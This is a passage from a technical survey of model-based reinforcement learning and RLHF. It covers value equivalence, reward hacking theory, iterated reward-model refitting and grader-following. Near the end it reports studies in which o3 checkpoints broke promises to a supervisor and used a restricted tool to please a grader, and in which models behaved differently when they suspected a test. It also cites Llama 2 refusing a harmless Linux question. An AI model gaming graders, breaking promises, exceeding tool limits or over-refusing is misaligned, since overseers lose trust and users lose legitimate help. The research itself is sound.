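Ignoring irrelevant features becomes a problem if those features later become relevant. If the agent in the example later had to find a room with the light on, the prize model would be useless to it, while the light model would be exactly right. In their course slides *Iterative Value-Aware Modeling Learning*, Choi and Zhang object that ignoring features gives up the chance to reuse a model for other tasks, which is one of the usual reasons for learning a model.

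Fitting a model by likelihood does not guarantee transfer either. When Lambert and colleagues gave cart-pole agents with such models new target positions, control got worse the further the target was from the positions in the training data. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, argues that objective mismatch is often tolerable on a single task but becomes critical when the environment changes. Developers who can list the likely future tasks can add their value functions to 𝒱. Each addition makes the model more reusable but leaves fewer simple models that qualify.

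Risk causes a different problem, because value functions record only averages. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with one state and two actions, both worth 0 on average. Always choosing the risky action leads to a total anywhere between −2 and 2 with equal probability, and the worst tenth of these totals average −1.8. An agent that wants to avoid large losses should therefore always choose the safer action. But in a proper value-equivalent model, the risky action's total can be exactly 0 every time, so the two actions look equally good.

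Kastner and colleagues prove that proper value equivalence guarantees optimal planning only for goals that depend on the mean total reward alone. A model that matched the whole distribution of total reward for every policy would be enough for any attitude to risk, but it is impractical to learn. They therefore let developers choose which statistics the model must match. For example, a model that matches the mean and variance is enough for an agent that trades one off against the other.

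In three small environments, Kastner and colleagues fitted models to the first two moments of total reward, which determine its mean and variance, and planned to maximize the average of the worst half of outcomes. These models led to better policies than proper value-equivalent models in all three. In an option-trading task, their method also outperformed a model fitted by likelihood, and its lead was larger when the state had six irrelevant dimensions than when it had two.

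## Should a reward model be fitted and tested for the policy it trains?

Under value equivalence, an environment model can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect the value calculations for a chosen set of policies. Similar errors might be acceptable in a reward model, as long as it is right about the policies that training could produce.

### Ranking only the policies within reach

A proxy is equivalent to the true reward for a set of policies Π if both put those policies in the same order:

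Ĵ(π₁) > Ĵ(π₂) exactly when J(π₁) > J(π₂), for all π₁ and π₂ in Π

Here Ĵ is the expected proxy reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the definition. The parallel with environment models is an inference, and it is loose because value equivalence requires equal values, while this definition requires only the same order.

A STARC distance of zero requires equivalence for all policies. A KL limit seems to require less, because only policies with KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ λ are within reach. In the ten-answer case, the proxy overrates only answer 0, the worst, so

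Ĵ(π) − J(π) = 2 · π(answer 0)

The proxy is exact for every policy that never gives answer 0, and wrong by 2 for the policy that always does. But a KL limit only caps the probability of answer 0 and never rules it out.

| KL limit (nats) | Highest possible probability of answer 0 | Largest overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 22% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 53% | 1.07 |
| 6.9 | 100% | 2 |

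If training under a limit of 0.1 doesn't lower the proxy reward, the true reward can fall by at most 0.07. The limit therefore reduces the possible damage, much as the coverage inequality does.

A KL limit does not make exact equivalence between the proxy and the true reward any easier to achieve. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable on a set of policies Π if moving from one policy in Π to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. They prove that if Π contains an open set (a policy together with all policies close enough to it), then an unhackable proxy is either equivalent to the true reward or gives every policy the same value, unless the true reward itself is constant. They don't discuss KL limits, but the theorem still applies because even a tight limit leaves an open set. For a single prompt, nearby policies can differ by moving a little probability from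 any answer to any other. A proxy that orders all of these policies correctly must be a positive multiple of the true reward plus a constant, so it orders every other policy correctly too.

A proxy can more easily be unhackable when the set of policies is finite. In one of their examples, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either clean a room or leave it, but hackable if the robot can also act at random. Always cleaning only the attic then earns a proxy reward and a true reward of 1, while always cleaning the kitchen, and the attic 90% of the time, earns a lower proxy reward of 0.9 but a higher true reward of 1.9.

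Skalse and colleagues conclude that it may be better to treat learned rewards as aids to training a policy than as specifications to optimize. They add that their definition is strict and that a hackable proxy might still be safe under limited optimization. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the theory to environment models. It finds a similar impossibility for large sets of policies, but no matching guarantee for finite ones.

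The smallest useful set contains the reference policy and the trained policy. For the ten answers, the proxy orders this pair correctly at β = 0.5, where both rewards rise, but not at β = 0.1, where the true reward falls. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a guarantee for such a pair, a reference policy and the optimal policy for the repaired proxy. But developers don't know the second policy until they have trained it, and changing the proxy changes that policy.

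### Objective mismatch in RLHF

Lambert and Calandra (2023) argue in *The Alignment Ceiling* that RLHF suffers from objective mismatch, a problem they and others named in 2020 in model-based reinforcement learning. There, the mismatch is between the environment model and the policy. RLHF adds a third component, the evaluation of the finished system, because no environment supplies a true reward. A policy can therefore score highly with the reward model and still do badly on benchmarks or in human votes.

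Developers tend to treat a rising reward as proof that the system is improving. They also use extra compute to find settings that make the reward rise steadily, which Lambert and Calandra think makes a mismatch between reward and performance more likely. They cite the refusal of Llama 2's chat model to explain how to kill a Linux process as one symptom. DPO ties the reward model and the policy together, which removes one source of mismatch, but developers still have to choose the right preference data and evaluations.

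*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper that describes the problem without measuring it. Many remedies from model-based reinforcement learning don't carry over directly, because they rely on the environment's true reward. Another option is an outer loop, in which developers collect feedback on the current system, refit the reward model and train again. OpenAI has used such a loop to make ChatGPT less evasive and less wordy.

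### Refitting the reward model in rounds

The ten answers show why this can help. Suppose a developer samples pairs of different answers from a policy and checks the original proxy on them.

| Source of the pairs | Pairs containing answer 0 | Accuracy of the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Policy trained at β = 0.5 | 3.5% | 96.5% |
| Policy trained at β = 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

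Labeling a few pairs of answers from the last policy would expose the error. But hardly any of those pairs give information about the order of the other nine answers, so a reward model fitted only to them could lose what it had learned from the old data.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of this loop. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy answered 1,000 instructions twice each, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled each pair of answers. Wolf and colleagues then fitted a new proxy reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, and trained the policy on it for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty. They used eight random seeds for nearly every variant.

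In the first round, the gold score fell below zero beyond a KL of about 200 nats. When each round restarted from the original policy, the score stayed positive even at high KL by the fourth round. Pooling the preference data from all rounds worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. This may be mostly because the pool was larger, since a fixed-size sample from all the rounds did only slightly better than the newest data alone. Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

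Averaging the scores or parameters of all the proxies so far did not clearly improve on using the latest one. With larger, 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores did almost as well as pooling the data.

The policy each round started from also mattered, and restarting from the original policy was the most robust choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting partway between the two helped on average, but the worst runs still did not recover. A better reward model may therefore fail to repair a policy that has already exploited a worse one.

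They also compared the proxy and gold scores using maximum mean discrepancy, which grew again at high KL in every round. It compares the two distributions of scores, not the two scores of each answer, so it can miss serious errors. If all ten answers are equally likely, a proxy that exactly reverses their order has the same distribution of scores as the true reward, and the discrepancy is zero.

The rounds are not guaranteed to converge. A reward model is *performatively stable* if refitting it on answers from the policy it produces gives the same reward model. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees convergence to a stable reward model if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. They note that PPO generally violates this condition. In the ten-answer case at β = 0.1, raising the score of answer 0 from 1.3 to 1.7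 raises its probability from 11% to 87%.

### Updating the reward model during training

Labelling new answers in every round is expensive. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead refits the reward model on the old data, giving more weight to answers that the current policy has become more likely to write. The policy kept improving after ordinary PPO had stalled. But reweighting can't add missing answers. In the ten-answer case, there is an 82% chance that 200 answers from the reference policy don't include answer 0, and then no weighting would reveal the error. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the policy's latest answers during PPO, and reports faster training and better results on a separate test set.

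The Real-Time Aligned Reward Model (R2M), from Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, changes at every training step. Besides the text of an answer, it takes in the policy's hidden states, the internal activations from which the policy predicts each token. A training step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and R2M stores the hidden states from its last layer.
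2. A small attention module combines these with the reward model's own representation of the answer, and a scoring layer turns the result into a number. The hidden states get little weight at first and more as training goes on.
3. The optimizer updates the policy, which also refreshes the hidden states.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group become a new preference pair. R2M updates the attention module and the scoring layer with a Bradley-Terry loss on this pair and an entropy loss that spreads the group's scores apart. The large language model inside the reward model stays frozen.

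Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with RLOO and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers.

| | Win rate adjusted for length | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.9% | 22.6% |
| Frozen reward model | 28.4% | 30.2% |
| Updated scoring layer, no hidden states | 31.0% | 31.8% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 38.2% |
| R2M with noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% | 26.4% |
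| R2M without the Bradley-Terry loss | 31.5% | 35.7% |

On a summarization task, the win rate rose from 75.3% with the frozen reward model to 81.6% with R2M. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs also rose from 72.3% to 78.6% after it was trained alongside the Llama policy.

The pairs in step 4 come from R2M's own scores, so the process adds no new human judgment. In the ten-answer case, any group containing answer 0 would produce a pair with answer 0 as the winner, and the update would reinforce the error. R2M may therefore improve a reward model that is mostly right about the policy's best answers, but we can't rely on it to correct one that is confidently wrong about them.

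It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from matching the reward model to the policy. About half of the improvement in the length-adjusted win rate remains without the Bradley-Terry loss, when the only objective is to spread the scores apart. Under RLOO, a wider spread acts like a larger step size. That can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO divides by the spread and R2M helped about as much there, raising the win rate from 29.5% to 35.6%.

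### What a close match can cost

A reward model fitted to one policy may fail to train a new one. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a policy while learning a reward from comparisons of short clips of its behavior. Then they froze the reward and used it to train new policies from scratch. They varied the first policy's training budget, up to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same.

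A larger budget made the first policy better and the new ones worse. With the largest budget, nearly all the clips showed successful running. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward therefore guided untrained policies poorly, because they still had to learn to run well. They found no significant effect of the budget in small grid environments.

In one of those environments, the agent earns reward for staying in one of two rooms. The first policy rarely visited the other room, and some learned rewards gave spuriously high scores there. Several new policies earned almost no true reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first one. The averaging barely changed the first policy's performance, so testing that policy alone would have missed the problem. Developers of language models could have the same problem when they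 reuse a reward model for their next base model.

Frequent refitting can also hide errors. If the policy has stopped giving answer 0, tests on its current answers will not include answer 0, and a reward model fitted only to the newest data could start to overrate that answer again. Refitting also makes progress harder to measure, because a higher average score could mean either a better policy or a reward model that gives higher scores. If annotators consistently miss some kind of error, refitting to their labels will not correct it. Wolf and colleagues could not have detected this problem, because the same gold model labelled their data and scored their policies.

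A test tied to one policy is also hard to share as a public benchmark. It uses answers from that policy at one stage of training, so a team with a different policy has to collect and label its own. Mixed results from Wen and colleagues suggest that testing on the policy's own answers may help little if those answers come from before training. A reasonable compromise is to reject poor reward models with a public benchmark, then use each remaining candidate in a short training run or large best-of-n sample and label some of the resulting answers.

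### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A test on current answers would be more informative about future ones if it also showed why the reward model prefers an answer. Some reward models are language models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared such reasons with those of human experts. GPT-5 split each expert's explanation into separate points, the model under test listed its five main reasons, and another language model matched the two lists one to one. *Rationale consistency* is the average share of the expert's points that the model also gives.

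Among 19 models, o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, the user asked for advertisements within a limit of 100, and both models chose the same answer as the expert. But o3 checked that the ads kept to the limit, while o3-mini gave credit for emoji and for a heading that said the ads were within the limit. A policy trained on o3-mini's verdicts could learn to add the heading and ignore the limit.

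Training a model only to give correct verdicts can make its reasons for them worse. This training lowered one model's rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for matching the experts' reasons as well as their verdicts, its consistency rose to 0.37.

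They then trained a policy on each kind of reward model. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, a benchmark for chat models, the policy scored 69.1% with the reward model trained on reasons and 62.0% with the one trained on verdicts alone. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping intervals. The reward model trained on reasons was also more accurate on two benchmarks (87.1% against 84.9% on RM-Bench, and 82.0% against 75.7% on JudgeBench), so the policy's higher scores could come from better reasons, better verdicts, or both.

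Rationale consistency is an imperfect measure of soundness. It doesn't count valid reasons that the expert left out, and even the best models scored only about 0.4. A model may also settle on a verdict first and then produce reasons to justify it. Still, rationale consistency showed a difference between o3 and o3-mini that preference accuracy could not detect.

### Policies that learn to please the grader

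The trained policy can also do the right thing for the wrong reason, so a good gold score is not enough to show that it is aligned. Developers have to look for specific faults, as with the robot in *CRITICHACK* that learned to open the wrong drawer. They also need to know what the policy would do if its grader rewarded something else. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a policy that does what they intend behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards.

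In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows a grader or its developers when the two want opposite behaviors. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one behavior and developers who want the opposite, and the other copy's documents reversed the two. The difference in behavior between the copies measures how strongly the model follows the grader. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the models could not simply copy an example.

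They applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then complete its task only by using that tool.

| Share of promises broken | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards completing the task, developers want honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, developers want the task completed | 24% | 9% |

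The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, where sensitivity to the grader rose during training but sensitivity to other parties changed little. An open model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests followed the grader by an average of 86 points when the grader and another party disagreed, compared with 33 for the original model.

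The method has some support from a test on models with known aims. Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the method identified the right party each time. But the fine-tuning has side effects. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model break far fewer promises than before, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty. The gap between the two copies is therefore more informative than how often either one breaks promises. Another limitation is that the trend over training comes from a single run.

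A policy may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on this work, includes cases where models treated a stated grader preference as a trap and sided with the user or developer instead.

The late checkpoint would have nearly always kept its promises in a test whose grader rewarded honesty. Regret measured in that test would be low, even with a perfect gold reward, and would give no warning of how the same model behaves when it expects a reward for finishing the task.
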